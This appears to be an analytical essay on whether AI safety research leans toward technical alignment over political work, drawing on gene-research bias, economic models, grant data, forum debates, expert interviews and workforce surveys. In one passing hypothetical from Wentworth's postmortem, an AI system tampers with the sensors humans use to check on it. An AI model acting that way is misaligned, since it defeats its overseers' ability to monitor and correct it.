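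The popular genes are to some extent the important ones, which partly justifies the attention they get. The most studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least studied to show signs of importance, such as a link to a human trait in large genetic surveys, but they got 13 times as much attention. This comparison is rough because the two ratios measure different things. Funding shows a similar pattern. The features of a gene and the dates of early work on its relatives predicted how much the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent on it with a correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.43 for known links to disease. One neglected gene, C1orf106, had the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, yet nobody followed it up until shortly before the study.

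Later work has narrowed down the stage at which researchers neglect little-known genes. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* looked at experiments that measure thousands of genes at once. Little-known genes often turned up in the results, but researchers tended to leave them out in favour of familiar ones when they summarised and wrote up their findings. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* reports the same habit early in the pandemic. Genes that large surveys had linked to the disease got little attention unless biologists had already studied them for other reasons, although it was too soon to say how much each gene mattered.

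This is good evidence that convenience and habit can shape a whole science for decades. If it happened in biomedicine, where patients and drug companies have strong reasons to want researchers to study the right genes, it could also happen in AI safety, where feedback about what works is much weaker. Stoeger and colleagues suspect that the pattern is general, and note that mathematicians studied smooth curves almost exclusively for centuries before taking up infinitely rough ones.

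Stoeger and colleagues did not ask biologists which genes they thought were important. A biologist who leaves an obscure gene out of her paper may think it doesn't matter. Or she may think it matters a great deal but expect reviewers to prefer a famous gene, or believe that a junior scientist can't risk three years on something that may lead nowhere. Stoeger and colleagues mention this career risk. The gene data therefore support the work claim, in a field other than AI, but are not evidence for or against the belief claim.

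### A model in which nobody is mistaken

*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows that a group of perfectly rational people can end up searching much as the drunk does in the joke, where he looks for his keys under the streetlight because the light is better there.

In their model, several people choose among projects without knowing whether each one's value is low, medium or high, though they know how common each kind is. In the first period, people take turns picking a project, and they can see what others have picked but not what it was worth. Everyone then learns the value of every project that someone tried. In the second period, they choose again and can switch to the best project found. If several people choose the same project, each gets its full value. Finding a good project therefore helps everyone, but when a project turns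 out to be bad, only the person who tried it gets the low value.

One of the paper's numerical examples has five people and five projects. Each project has a 70% chance of being low (worth 0), a 10% chance of being medium (worth 6) and a 20% chance of being high (worth 15), so an unknown project is worth 0.1 × 6 + 0.2 × 15 = 3.6 on average. If nobody knows what any project is worth at the start, each person tries a different one, because they have no reason to double up. The chance that at least one of them finds a high project is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If someone does, everyone can move to it in the second period.

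Now suppose everyone learns at the start that one project is medium. A person who picks it twice gets 12. A person who explores instead can expect 3.6 in the first period. In the second, she has a 20% chance of getting 15 and otherwise goes back to the medium project for 6, which averages 7.8. Her expected total is 11.4, so she does better to stay with the known project. Everyone else reasons the same way, so nobody finds a high project.

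| What people know at the start | Chance of finding a high project | Expected total for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 73 |
| One project is low | 59% | 67 |
| One project is medium | 0% | 60 |
| One project is high | 100% | 150 |

The group would be better off if someone explored. The explorer would lose 0.6 on average, but each of the other four would gain 1.8, because of the 20% chance of moving from a project worth 6 to one worth 15. Nobody explores, because the explorer gets none of the others' gains. But if high projects were much more common, people would explore for their own sake, and if they were much rarer, the group would be right to settle for the medium one.

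Everyone in this example knows that the medium project is probably not the best available, and knows exactly how likely it is that a better one exists. A survey of their opinions would find no bias, even though all five choose the medium project. The model also gives everyone the same skills, so it can explain why a group crowds around an early success, but it can't show whether mathematicians prefer mathematical problems.

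Real people behave roughly as the model predicts. Hoelzemann and colleagues recruited 180 participants, mostly students, for an online experiment run from Vienna in December 2024. In groups of five, they looked for gems hidden in five mountains. Each mountain had a 60% chance of holding a topaz, the least valuable gem, a 20% chance of holding a ruby and a 20% chance of holding a diamond. In some rounds, the players saw what one mountain held before they started.

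When that gem was a ruby, the medium prize, the share of hidden mountains that players tried fell by 39 percentage points compared with rounds in which they saw nothing. They were 56% less likely to find a diamond when there was one, but their earnings fell by only about 5% because a ruby still paid fairly well. Seeing a topaz made no significant difference. The ruby's effect shrank when only three players could profit from the same mountain, and disappeared when only one could, because latecomers then had to look elsewhere.

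Hoelzemann and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in research on the genetic causes of 5,519 diseases between 1980 and 2019. They used a database that scores the evidence linking each gene to each disease, and counted the top 10% of scores as breakthroughs and the next 30% as medium. For example, in 1982 researchers found a moderate link between a gene called APOA1 and Tangier disease, a rare disease that causes very low levels of "good" cholesterol. They concentrated on that gene and did not identify the true cause, a different gene, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, a rare disease that affects the colon, found only weak leads. Researchers searched more widely and identified the cause by 1991, with a similar number of papers.

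Across the sample, diseases with a medium lead by 2000 were 11 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough than diseases with only weak leads, after adjusting for the type of disease and the number of papers. That comparison could mislead if diseases with medium leads were harder to begin with. Hoelzemann and colleagues therefore used the fact that researchers tend to start with genes that humans share with mice, because those are cheaper to study. The share of these genes that are medium leads varies widely between diseases, largely by luck, so comparing diseases by that share comes closer to a random experiment. Their main estimate is that a medium lead makes a breakthrough 16 percentage points less likely and delays it by 2.8 years.

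The delay remained when Hoelzemann and colleagues looked only at diseases for which someone had found a breakthrough gene by 2019. This suggests that scientists don't stick with a medium gene just because there is nothing better to find. The drop in breakthroughs was also concentrated in diseases that few scientists studied, as the model predicts.

The closest parallel in AI safety is within technical research. Suppose one method for making AI systems safer works fairly well, and anyone can build on it. Each researcher may find it sensible to refine that method, even if they all suspect it won't be enough for more powerful systems. John Wentworth's complaint that alignment researchers avoid the hard part of the problem could be true for this reason, even if none of them is wrong about which part is hard.

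The model applies less well to the choice between alignment and political work. It assumes that all projects pursue the same goal and that everyone can switch to the best one once someone finds it. But someone who makes progress against power concentration has not found a better way to prevent takeover, and an alignment researcher can't move into constitutional law next year just because a lawyer has shown that the work is worthwhile. To explain why technical people stay out of political work, we need to know how hard it is for them to switch.

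### The price of changing topics

The best estimate of how much money it takes to change what scientists study comes from medical research. The NIH funds many projects that scientists propose themselves, but it also offers grants for work on topics it chooses. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) based the estimate on how scientists responded to these targeted grants. According to a commentary from the American Council on Science and Health (ACSH), the data covered 2002 to 2009, and Myers measured how far a scientist would have to move by comparing the words in her past abstracts with those in the grant description. If scientists apply for a distant topic only when it comes with much more money, the extra money indicates how reluctant they are to move that far.

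Myers concluded that even a small change of direction takes substantial funding. According to the abstract of an earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", took four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. That implies an increase from about $330,000 a year to $1.3 million.

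The mathematician in the first section stayed in alignment because she was five times as effective there. Myers's result makes such large ratios more plausible, although the two numbers measure different things. The fourfold increase has to compensate for new equipment, lost time, the chance of not getting the grant, and the scientist's attachment to her old subject. It also applies to moves between neighbouring topics in medicine. Going from learning theory to arms control is presumably a much bigger move, but multiplying the $1 million by some number of standard deviations wouldn't give a reliable price for it.

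The quality of the work may also suffer. *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* finds that research has less impact the further scientists move from their past work. An anonymous referee (2025) praised the paper's data but suggested that the paper neglects some benefits of moving, and that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals want might explain part of the fall in impact.

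AI safety researchers may be easier to move to a new research area than medical scientists. Much of the difficulty of switching comes from things that build up over a career, such as a laboratory, a reputation and a group of students who need supervision. A graduate who has just heard about AI risk has none of these. If switching gets harder with age, a field that hires twenty-five-year-olds mainly into alignment will still have mostly alignment researchers twenty years later, whatever they come to believe.

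At ordinary grant sizes, a donor who announces a new priority will mostly hear from people who were already working near it. Donors can therefore shape a field more easily by choosing whom to bring in than by redirecting the people already there. Myers also found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost, so paying scientists to change direction isn't necessarily wasteful. But a donor who wants more research on power concentration would probably get it more cheaply from people who already study coups and constitutions than from alignment researchers, even if the alignment researchers were more worried about it.

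## What researchers say about why they chose their problems

AI safety researchers' accounts of why they chose their problems are like medical case reports, in which a doctor describes what happened to one patient. Such evidence can show that something happens and suggest how, but not how often. We can learn more about researchers' reasons from these accounts than from a headcount, but people who discuss their careers on internet forums are a small, self-selected group, and many of them are describing other people's motives. Even an honest researcher may not know why a problem appealed to her.

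### Easy and hard problems within alignment

John Wentworth's December 2024 postmortem on the alignment field describes in detail how easy problems might come to dominate it. He imagines two computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, who each spend a few months on a research problem. Alice chooses eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when something has fooled the humans checking it. Bob chooses debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge find the truth. Alice learns why her problem is hard, realises she is making no progress, and moves to technical work on governance. Bob gets some small results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him.

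This can happen even if neither Alice nor Bob prefers easy work. Funders can see that Bob is producing something, but they can't easily tell whether it makes humanity safer. If the same thing happens across the field, most of the people who stay will be working on problems that yield quick results. Wentworth points out that this would happen even if the easy problems were the right ones to work on.

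Wentworth thinks people also avoid hard problems on their own. In his third example, a researcher named Carol notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors humans use to check on it. She briefly wonders how to manage without reliable sensors, sees nowhere to start, and returns to something easier. Afterwards she finds a justification, such as that the easier version will still be useful. In a later comment, Wentworth said that researchers he had argued with rarely insisted their work would solve alignment, but kept believing it was valuable. If he is right, they have a biased view of their own research, but not necessarily of the danger, since Carol may be as afraid of takeover as before.

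As a remedy, Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, because they know enough applied mathematics to see ways to approach the hard problems. He blames effective altruism's student clubs for recruiting ordinary science undergraduates instead. He also wants the recruits to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that they don't pick up its habits.

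Wentworth assumed that most alignment researchers work on the wrong problems, linking to arguments for this rather than trying to prove it, and apologised to the researchers whose thoughts he was guessing at. Some readers recognised what he described. One recalled that five years earlier, people would openly admit that the real problems were too difficult and that they needed to eat and have friends, so they would look for something fundable that was vaguely related to safety. Another described making several attempts at the hard problems, each lasting months, alone and without funding, and burning out each time. A third said they were much happier after giving up constantly chasing papers, and would have done so sooner if short-term grants had not required visible progress.

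Others did not recognise it at all. One reader said that nearly all the alignment researchers they knew claimed to be working on the main problem, and that about 90% were doing work that looked useful for it. But another reader, who had met 100 to 200 people in AI safety over two years, thought the vast majority had chosen comfortable, tractable work. Both reports may be accurate but describe different people. The two readers may also disagree about what the main problem is, in which case they could classify the same researcher differently.

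The best reply Wentworth received defended much of what he calls streetlighting as a sensible focus on tractable work. Solving a simplified version of a problem first is a standard technique in mathematics and engineering. Researchers also disagree about which parts of alignment are hard. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, once described 27 disagreements with the list drawn up by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. Someone who ignores tractability to work on a supposed core problem could therefore spend years on something irrelevant. The commenter thought this had probably wasted as much effort as streetlighting had.

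The commenter's example was decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. They recalled, without being sure, that it once took up about 30% of alignment researchers' time. They understood that around 2012 MIRI's leaders thought several problems needed solving and focused on decision theory because it was the one they could best hire for. If so, MIRI's leaders knew they were choosing a problem based on who was available to work on it. Decision theory is also among the most abstract topics in alignment research, so a problem can suit the available researchers without being easy.

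Another commenter thought interpretability research might follow the same path as neural networks, which many researchers in language and vision dismissed for years as superficial pattern matching that avoided the real problem of meaning. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and hardly anyone noticed an important paper on how performance improves as models grow. Yet AI advanced by scaling up neural networks. Wentworth mostly agreed about interpretability, though he considered 90% of the work in it poor. He said that if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have, interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems. This is a big exception to his complaint, since interpretability is one of the most popular kinds of alignment research.

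His remedy may not work either. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, replied that only about 20% of its recent participants were undergraduates. The commenter who defended tractable work added that dozens of people with doctorates in physics or machine learning already worked in alignment. If Wentworth thinks most of them are working on easy problems, recruiting more people like them won't help much unless the incentives change. The commenter suggested paying researchers more when their results are hard to show, and holding workshops where they can present progress that ordinary conferences would not recognise.

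### Alignment and politics

In March 2025, the computer scientist Stephen Casper accused the field of a different bias. He wrote that AI safety had been "overwhelmingly filled with highly technical people trained to solve well-posed technical problems", and that this helped to explain its focus on alignment. He compared AI with nuclear weapons, which engineers have more or less "aligned" because they reliably destroy cities when their owners want them to, but the world is still in danger of nuclear war because of its institutions. Casper wants the field to concentrate on helping governments oversee AI, making developers more accountable, and preparing for disasters.

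Wentworth and Casper both use the streetlight idea to criticize alignment researchers. Wentworth thinks they avoid the hardest technical problems, and he wants recruits with more technical ability. Casper instead thinks they neglect political problems, which need people who understand institutions. Following Wentworth's advice would mean hiring physicists, who presumably know no more about legislation than the computer scientists already in the field.

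Both complaints could be justified, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. If Bob keeps working on debate because it gives him quick results, that doesn't show that he underrates the risk of an AI-enabled dictatorship. The pressure to show results can even move technical people towards governance, as it does Alice after she fails to make progress on her alignment problem.

Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, challenged Casper to name the people he was arguing against. Byrnes said that practically every technical alignment researcher he could think of talked about governance and competitive races all the time, and he denied that they generally believed solving alignment would be enough. Casper named no one, but replied that large parts of the community acted as if they believed it, including most people working on interpretability, deception, or ways to supervise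 more capable systems. Byrnes called this circular, because Casper was picking out a group by its technical work and then using that work to show what the group believed.

Byrnes is right about the inference, but his own observation doesn't settle what alignment researchers believe either. A researcher might talk constantly about the politics of races between AI companies because she thinks haste makes misaligned takeover more likely, and still think power concentration is very unlikely.

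Casper and Byrnes also disagree about the danger itself. Casper thinks it more likely than not that developers are already good enough at alignment. If he is right, the field is putting too much effort into alignment, whatever the reason. Otherwise, researchers' focus on alignment may need no psychological explanation. Byrnes told him he should have written two posts, one arguing that alignment is easy and the other that governance is in trouble.

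One technical researcher who replied to Casper largely agreed about the problem, but did technical work because it was their comparative advantage. Almost all of their donations went to AI governance. They thought, though not confidently, that most technical safety researchers around Berkeley and San Francisco were in a similar position.

The donations make this account more convincing. Someone who can't draft a law can pay someone who can, so a researcher's training limits her donations much less than her career. But donations don't reveal donors' probability estimates either. A donor might give to governance work because it is short of money, even if she thinks alignment is the bigger problem.

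Technical researchers also have reasons for putting alignment first that don't depend on their skills and that a lawyer could accept as easily as a mathematician. According to another reply to Casper, if people can align or control AI systems much smarter than themselves, those systems will help solve today's coordination problems between institutions. Yudkowsky has argued that there is little point in discussing an arms race while nobody knows how to build a friendly AI, because every competitor would be racing to build an unfriendly one.

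MIRI later turned from technical research to politics, a change Seehrich and Schmidt (2025) discuss in a post about LessWrong, *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*. MIRI had concluded that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended the most advanced AI research, so it began trying to persuade policymakers and the public. It was still worried about misaligned AI, but now thought governments were better placed to prevent the catastrophe. Moving into political work is therefore no more reliable a sign of someone's beliefs than taking a job in alignment.

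Readers of Seehrich and Schmidt's post disagreed about whether LessWrong neglects governance. One judged 34% of a sample of AI posts clearly relevant to governance and another 12% possibly relevant. A second reader, going by the titles of the same posts, counted only 12% to 15%. Readers also disagreed about whether technical people were moving into governance. Charbel-Raphaël, a commenter, thought very few were willing to reconsider their careers or knew how to, and said there was little advanced training for those who were willing. Another reader passed on a friend's view that many of the most competent people had already moved and simply posted less.

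Technical researchers might also stay out of politics because they underestimate what they could achieve there. According to Seehrich and Schmidt, the campaign group ControlAI sent unsolicited emails to members of the British Parliament, got 60 meetings, and persuaded 20 of the people it met to sign a statement taking extinction risk from AI seriously. People in AI safety who heard about this were very surprised. Politicians risk little by signing a statement, so the result doesn't show that a campaign can change the law.

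### Technical work on social problems

Andrew Critch, a mathematician by training, thinks technical researchers should work on problems that involve more people. In 2020 he scored ten areas of AI research from 1 to 10 for how much they would help to prevent an existential catastrophe. He also scored how neglected each one was, meaning how far its technical progress fell short of what he thought necessary. He ordered the areas by the number of humans and AI systems in the simplest situation each applied to. Grouping his scores by the number of humans gives these averages:

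| Humans involved | Research areas | Average helpfulness | Average neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Robustness to unfamiliar conditions, agent foundations, multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| One | Preference learning, avoiding side effects, human-robot interaction, interpretability | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Several | Fairness, computational social choice, accountability | 7.0 | 5.0 |

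Critch thought that importance and neglect both rose roughly with social complexity. His scores, which he called "entirely subjective", fit this pattern for helpfulness but not for neglect. One exception is interpretability, which applies to one human and one AI system but scored 8 for helpfulness, the same as accountability. Critch rated agent foundations, the theory of how idealised agents reason, as the most neglected area, with a score of 8. Wentworth might agree, but Critch gave it only 3 for helpfulness.

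All ten areas are technical. Computational social choice, for example, studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Critch favors such work because he thinks that governments and the public will make demands of AI companies, and that companies can more easily dismiss a demand as impossible if nobody knows how to meet it. Computer scientists can remove that excuse by finding a method in advance. Alignment research usually concerns one AI system serving one person or institution, and Critch thinks it is inadequate for preventing existential catastrophes in a world with many of each.

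Critch's view is a counterexample to the idea that technical training leads people to dismiss social problems, though there could still be a tendency to do so. It also shows that people don't always neglect social problems because they lack the skills to work on them. Someone who can do preference learning could probably learn computational social choice without starting a new career. If few alignment researchers do, we would have to look at their beliefs, tastes, or employers for an explanation.

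Critch suggested another motive in a 2024 essay. He thinks AI researchers who want to help humanity are strongly drawn to any area that seems certain to be useful, because then they don't have to worry about corporate ethics or geopolitics. He argued that no area is certain to be useful. Users can ask an obedient AI system to help them build a dangerous one, and tools for understanding models can speed up a race between companies. Researchers therefore have to think about who will use their results and what for.

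Critch based these claims on about 15 years of following the debate and thousands of hours of conversation, but he named no particular researchers, so the claims are hard to check. One reader objected that ignoring politics can be reasonable. If AI that nobody can control is a much bigger danger than AI that obeys the wrong people, making AI more obedient will help on balance, even if some people misuse it. So whether a researcher is naive to ignore politics depends partly on how likely each danger is.

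### Problems that other people can see

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, made a different distinction in November 2025, between legible and illegible safety problems. Company leaders and policymakers understand the legible ones and are unlikely to allow the release of an AI system until someone has solved them. If a problem is illegible, they may allow the release without noticing that anything is wrong.

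Dai thinks work on legible problems, the ones leaders can see, may do little good or even cause harm, while making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. Suppose a company won't release a system until researchers solve problem A, but has never heard of problem B. If A takes ten years, researchers have ten years to work on B. Someone who helps solve A in seven years cuts the time for B by three years. Researchers and funders are also more likely to miss problems that leaders can't see, and so to neglect them.

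Dai's distinction differs from Wentworth's and Casper's, because both technical and political problems can be hard for leaders to understand. It also doesn't mean that researchers should avoid every legible problem. Dai acknowledged a counterargument and attributed it to Christiano: work on a legible problem can be a necessary step towards a less legible one. For example, researchers might learn to supervise today's models with human feedback, then use what they learn on systems too capable for people to check directly.

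Dai traces the idea to hearing that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. Dai had often said that more philosophers should work on alignment, but felt bad about the news without knowing why. Dai woke up one day with the explanation, and thinks the same reasoning had already been unconsciously guiding Dai's choice of problems. If Dai is right, a researcher can choose problems for a good reason without being able to say what it is. But Dai may instead have found the reason afterwards, and nobody else can tell which happened.

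Funders, too, may prefer work they can understand. In a forum discussion, one commenter thought that AI safety funding had leaned heavily towards technical work in recent years, probably because success is easier to judge there. Bob's funders keep paying him for the same reason in Wentworth's story. This pressure could favour easy alignment problems over hard ones, and alignment over politics, even if researchers' training made no difference. But the commenter offered no evidence about funders' motives, and agreed that people can be tempted the other way, since someone afraid of failure might prefer political work because its failures are harder for others to see.

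### What 17 experts said

Euan McLean of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024). He asked them what might go wrong with AI, what the field should do, and what mistakes it had made. Three said the field had underestimated public outreach and policy as ways to reduce AI risk. Two said that many of the field's mathematicians and computer scientists didn't value other disciplines enough.

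Not every topic came up in every interview, so the experts not counted in these numbers didn't necessarily disagree. McLean chose people partly for their variety of opinions and backgrounds, and partly because he could reach them. All of them took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available. The interviews are therefore better for finding explanations than for estimating how common they are.

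Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thought people in AI safety unconsciously wanted the solution to be technical and had persuaded themselves that the best way to save the world was "the work that I also happen to find fun and interesting". Jamie Bernardi instead blamed the past neglect of policy on a general mistrust of governments among rationalists (the community around LessWrong), along with a dislike of consensus views and too little faith in society's ability to coordinate. People who enjoy political work should be free of the bias Elmore describes, but a lawyer who shared the rationalists' opinions could neglect policy for Bernardi's reasons just as much as a programmer could.

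Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and economics, thought that many technical researchers misunderstand human values because they don't consult social scientists. They tend to assume that everyone shares the same common-sense values, whereas a social scientist would say that norms arise from how people interact. This is a plausible example of training affecting how people define a problem, although it concerns what alignment should aim for rather than how likely an AI takeover is.

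Critics' own experience can affect their priorities in the same way. *The Case for Non-Technical AI Safety/Alignment Growth & Funding* argues against focusing mainly on technical work, and its author admits to leaning towards law and policy because that is their background.

The interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* also offer little support for Wentworth's complaint, which he published later. Nine of the 17 experts worried that the field relied too much on theoretical arguments, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso doubted that Wentworth's own research would turn out to be useful for safety. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, defended MIRI's early theoretical work, arguing that there were no capable general-purpose models to experiment on at the time. Now that such models exist, he thinks the best work is all empirical. He openly lets the available tools influence which problems he recommends,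 and that seems reasonable.

When McLean asked how the field might prevent a catastrophe, eight people emphasised technical solutions and seven emphasised regulation. The most common account of how things could go wrong was takeover by misaligned AI, which seven people accepted to some degree and two explicitly argued against. One of those two, the alignment researcher Alex Turner, thought that if AI did take over, it would be because a human had asked it to. Nora Belrose, a machine learning researcher, put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1%, but gave around 5% to AI concentrating wealth and power so extremely that humanity never recovered. Despite her technical training, she rated a political danger as about five times more likely than a technical one. But McLean was looking for people who disagreed with one another, so we can't tell from his sample how unusual she is.

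Ben Garfinkel, posting as bgarfinkel on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed that people who study existential risks worry more about the ones that are hard to analyse, which is almost the reverse of the streetlight effect. Suppose they give each of ten dangers a 10% chance of being a serious threat to humanity's survival, and those estimates are accurate on average. If they could study all ten thoroughly, we would expect them to dismiss about nine. A danger they can't study well stays at 10%, so it ranks above most of those they have investigated. Takeover by misaligned AI could rank highly for this reason, even if nobody had found a way to work on it.

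## Who works on AI safety: surveys of training and headcounts

The composition claim, that people in AI safety have mostly technical training, is hard to check. The largest counts record what kind of organisation people work for, not what they studied, and the surveys that ask people about themselves are small and rely on volunteer respondents.

### Counting jobs

In 2022, Stephen McAleese, who posts on LessWrong, estimated that AI safety had about 300 full-time-equivalent workers in technical roles and 100 in non-technical roles such as policy and advocacy. In September 2025, he put the numbers at about 600 and 500. By these estimates, the technical share fell from 75% to 55% in three years, and 400 of the 700 added jobs were non-technical. If so, the complaint that the field is overwhelmingly technical is out of date.

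But the fall may be smaller than it looks. McAleese made the new estimate by listing organisations, then guessing from staff pages, LinkedIn and published work how many people at each one worked on AI safety. Of the 489 jobs at the non-technical organisations on his list, 294 are at organisations that already existed in 2022, when his estimate was only 100. Either these organisations have roughly tripled in size or the first estimate missed a lot of people.

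To draw his growth curves, McAleese assumed that every organisation had always been as big as it is now. Adding up his lists on that assumption gives a third row:

| Estimate | Technical | Non-technical | Technical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as estimated at the time | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| 2022, from the 2025 lists at 2025 staff sizes | about 400 | 294 | 58% |
| 2025 | 600 | 500 | 55% |

The assumption is crude, and McAleese agreed with a reader that it made his 2015 figure too high. The true share in 2022 was probably between 58% and 75%, so the field has become less technical, by anywhere from a few percentage points to 20.

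Readers also found gaps in the lists. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley group listed as having ten people, thought it had about 18. He added that many academics do safety work without calling it that, and that Chinese institutes were missing. Another reader thought Google DeepMind had at least 40 safety staff, not 30. On the non-technical side, an employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, listed as having 25 people, guessed that only about a quarter of its work was relevant. Someone else pointed out that the lists also omitted a large social science literature on AI governance. The errors run in both directions, so it is hard to say whether 55% is too high or too low.

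An April 2026 review of published material on AI safety hiring found no reliable headcount for 2026, and its author asked for one. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people working on safety at AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. This estimate is consistent with McAleese's totals but doesn't separate engineers from policy staff.

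### Jobs and degrees

McAleese counted technical jobs, but the claim of bias is about technical training. The count classifies a physicist who writes policy papers for a think tank as non-technical and an accountant at an interpretability company as technical.

The first kind of case seems common. One research manager at MATS, the training programme, has a background in plasma physics and worked on fusion power before doing AI policy research. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. Those who discussed governance said that many candidates were technically strong but didn't understand how government institutions work, such as how Congress differs from the executive branch. MATS did fewer interviews about governance than about technical work, so this is only an impression, but it suggests that many applicants for governance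 jobs are scientists or engineers.

The share of people in non-technical jobs who have technical degrees makes a big difference to the composition claim. If 95% of people in technical jobs and 10% of those in non-technical jobs have technical degrees, then technically trained people make up 56% of McAleese's 1,100. If the share in non-technical jobs is instead 50%, the figure is 75%. The field could therefore have hired hundreds of people for governance without much changing its mix of training. Comparing the risks that technical and governance staff worry about is also only a rough test of the effect of training, because some governance staff may have technical degrees.

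### What alignment researchers are like

In 2024, AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists who did no technical alignment work. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and donated $40 to charity for each eligible response. Most of the researchers were under 30. Among them, men outnumbered women almost nine to one, compared with about two to one among the effective altruists.

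One reader who had abandoned the survey suspected that it had mainly attracted junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the researchers had funding, 75% had done the work for more than a year, and 18% led or helped to lead an organisation. It also listed their employers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, although a company needed only one participant to be listed. The respondents seem to be mostly real alignment researchers, but ones who read those two forums and are willing to take surveys.

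More than 55% of respondents agreed that alignment should be a more multidisciplinary field. They expected their colleagues to be lukewarm about the idea, so they may have underestimated how many shared their view. In written answers, respondents asked for psychology, neuroscience, game theory, law, sociology and philosophy. Women were more likely than men to want other disciplines involved, and slightly less likely to think that an alignment researcher needs a background in a field such as computer science, mathematics or engineering.

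These answers are evidence against the claim, made by two of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety*, that the field looks down on everyone else. But it is easy to agree that more disciplines would be nice, and few respondents offered practical proposals for bringing them in. AE Studio also has a stake in the result, since it specialises in neglected approaches to alignment and concluded that the field needs more of them.

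The personality results bear on the question, from the nuclear waste surveys, of whether people who rate one danger highly are more worried in general. On a standard questionnaire, alignment researchers scored higher than the general population on neuroticism (sensitivity to negative emotion), extraversion, conscientiousness and openness. However, the effective altruists were also more neurotic than the general population, and they worked on causes ranging from poverty to animal welfare. A worried temperament might therefore help explain why people work on the world's problems, but not why some of them chose AI.

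Over 60% of the alignment researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, a political remedy that most of them presumably have no special skill at bringing about. If people favored solutions that use their own skills, technical researchers would want technical solutions, so this answer shows that training can be a poor guide to opinion. It doesn't show how they divide the risk between misaligned takeover and power concentration, since either could be a reason to want a pause.

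Nonlinear, an organisation that has supported AI safety projects, interviewed eleven people in the field about their careers. All of them had studied a STEM subject, most often computer science or mathematics, and most had at least started a PhD. Nonlinear warned that they were not a random sample. It was mainly looking for technical researchers, so their technical degrees were to be expected.

The order in which they acquired their skills and beliefs is more informative. Ethan Perez was good at mathematics in school, studied computer science, and then looked for a way to do good with it. Stephen Casper was heading for biology and bioinformatics until he read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of advanced AI, and switched to statistics and machine learning. Justin Shovelain chose his university courses in computer science, mathematics and physics because he thought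 they would help to reduce the risk of human extinction. So at least two of the eleven acquired their skills because of their beliefs.

### Who gets into the training programmes

A training programme, like a donor, may end up with technical people because it prefers them or because they are the ones who apply. For training programmes, at least, there are figures on rejected applicants. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports that 2,203 people applied for the programme's summer 2026 intake and 126 got offers. Applicants could choose more than one research track, so the rows below overlap.

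| Track | Applicants who chose it | Offers to those applicants | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 2.2% |

Among all applicants, 76% chose the empirical track, which means experiments on AI systems, and 20% chose policy and strategy. Among those with offers, the figures were 85% and 13%. Selection made the intake more technical, but most of the technical lean was already present among applicants. A programme's reputation partly determines who applies, though. MATS began as a programme for alignment research, so a lawyer may never have thought it was for her. In a comment on MATS's review of its winter 2023–24 programme, an AI policy worker similarly argued that the interests of that earlier cohort were a product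 of the programme and its selection process.

The tracks show what people wanted to work on, which isn't the same as what they had studied. MATS tells applicants that many successful fellows come from mathematics, physics, policy research or security studies, so prior experience of machine learning isn't essential, though it helps. For the empirical track, MATS based half of an applicant's score on research skills, 35% on machine learning, software engineering and mathematics, and 15% on soft skills. It also cut the research mark by 40% if the applicant's experience was in a distant field. These criteria are sensible for choosing people to run experiments but would be poor for choosing people to do other work.

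Even for technical work, the programme may have put too much weight on technical tests. MATS (2026) reviewed several intakes and found that scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in, but had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings of those admitted. Most people with low scores didn't get in, which makes any relationship harder to see. But the pattern appeared in three intakes, and the analysis recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight.

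Among 719 applicants to MATS's summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 programmes, interest in interpretability skewed most towards men and interest in governance skewed most towards women. Sex differences could therefore explain part of a gap between the risk estimates of alignment and governance researchers, as they did among scientists asked about nuclear risk.

### Too many researchers?

In 2025, a young applicant argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that AI safety training programmes were turning away the people the field most needed. He had counted over 20 full-time fellowships, only three of them for people who didn't want to do research. In his example, someone who is better than 94% of people at research but better than 99% at advocacy would fail to get a research fellowship and might conclude that the field had no use for her. He argued that the people who did get in would later be offered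 jobs in management and advocacy, even though they were better at research, because a fellowship had shown that they were committed to the cause.

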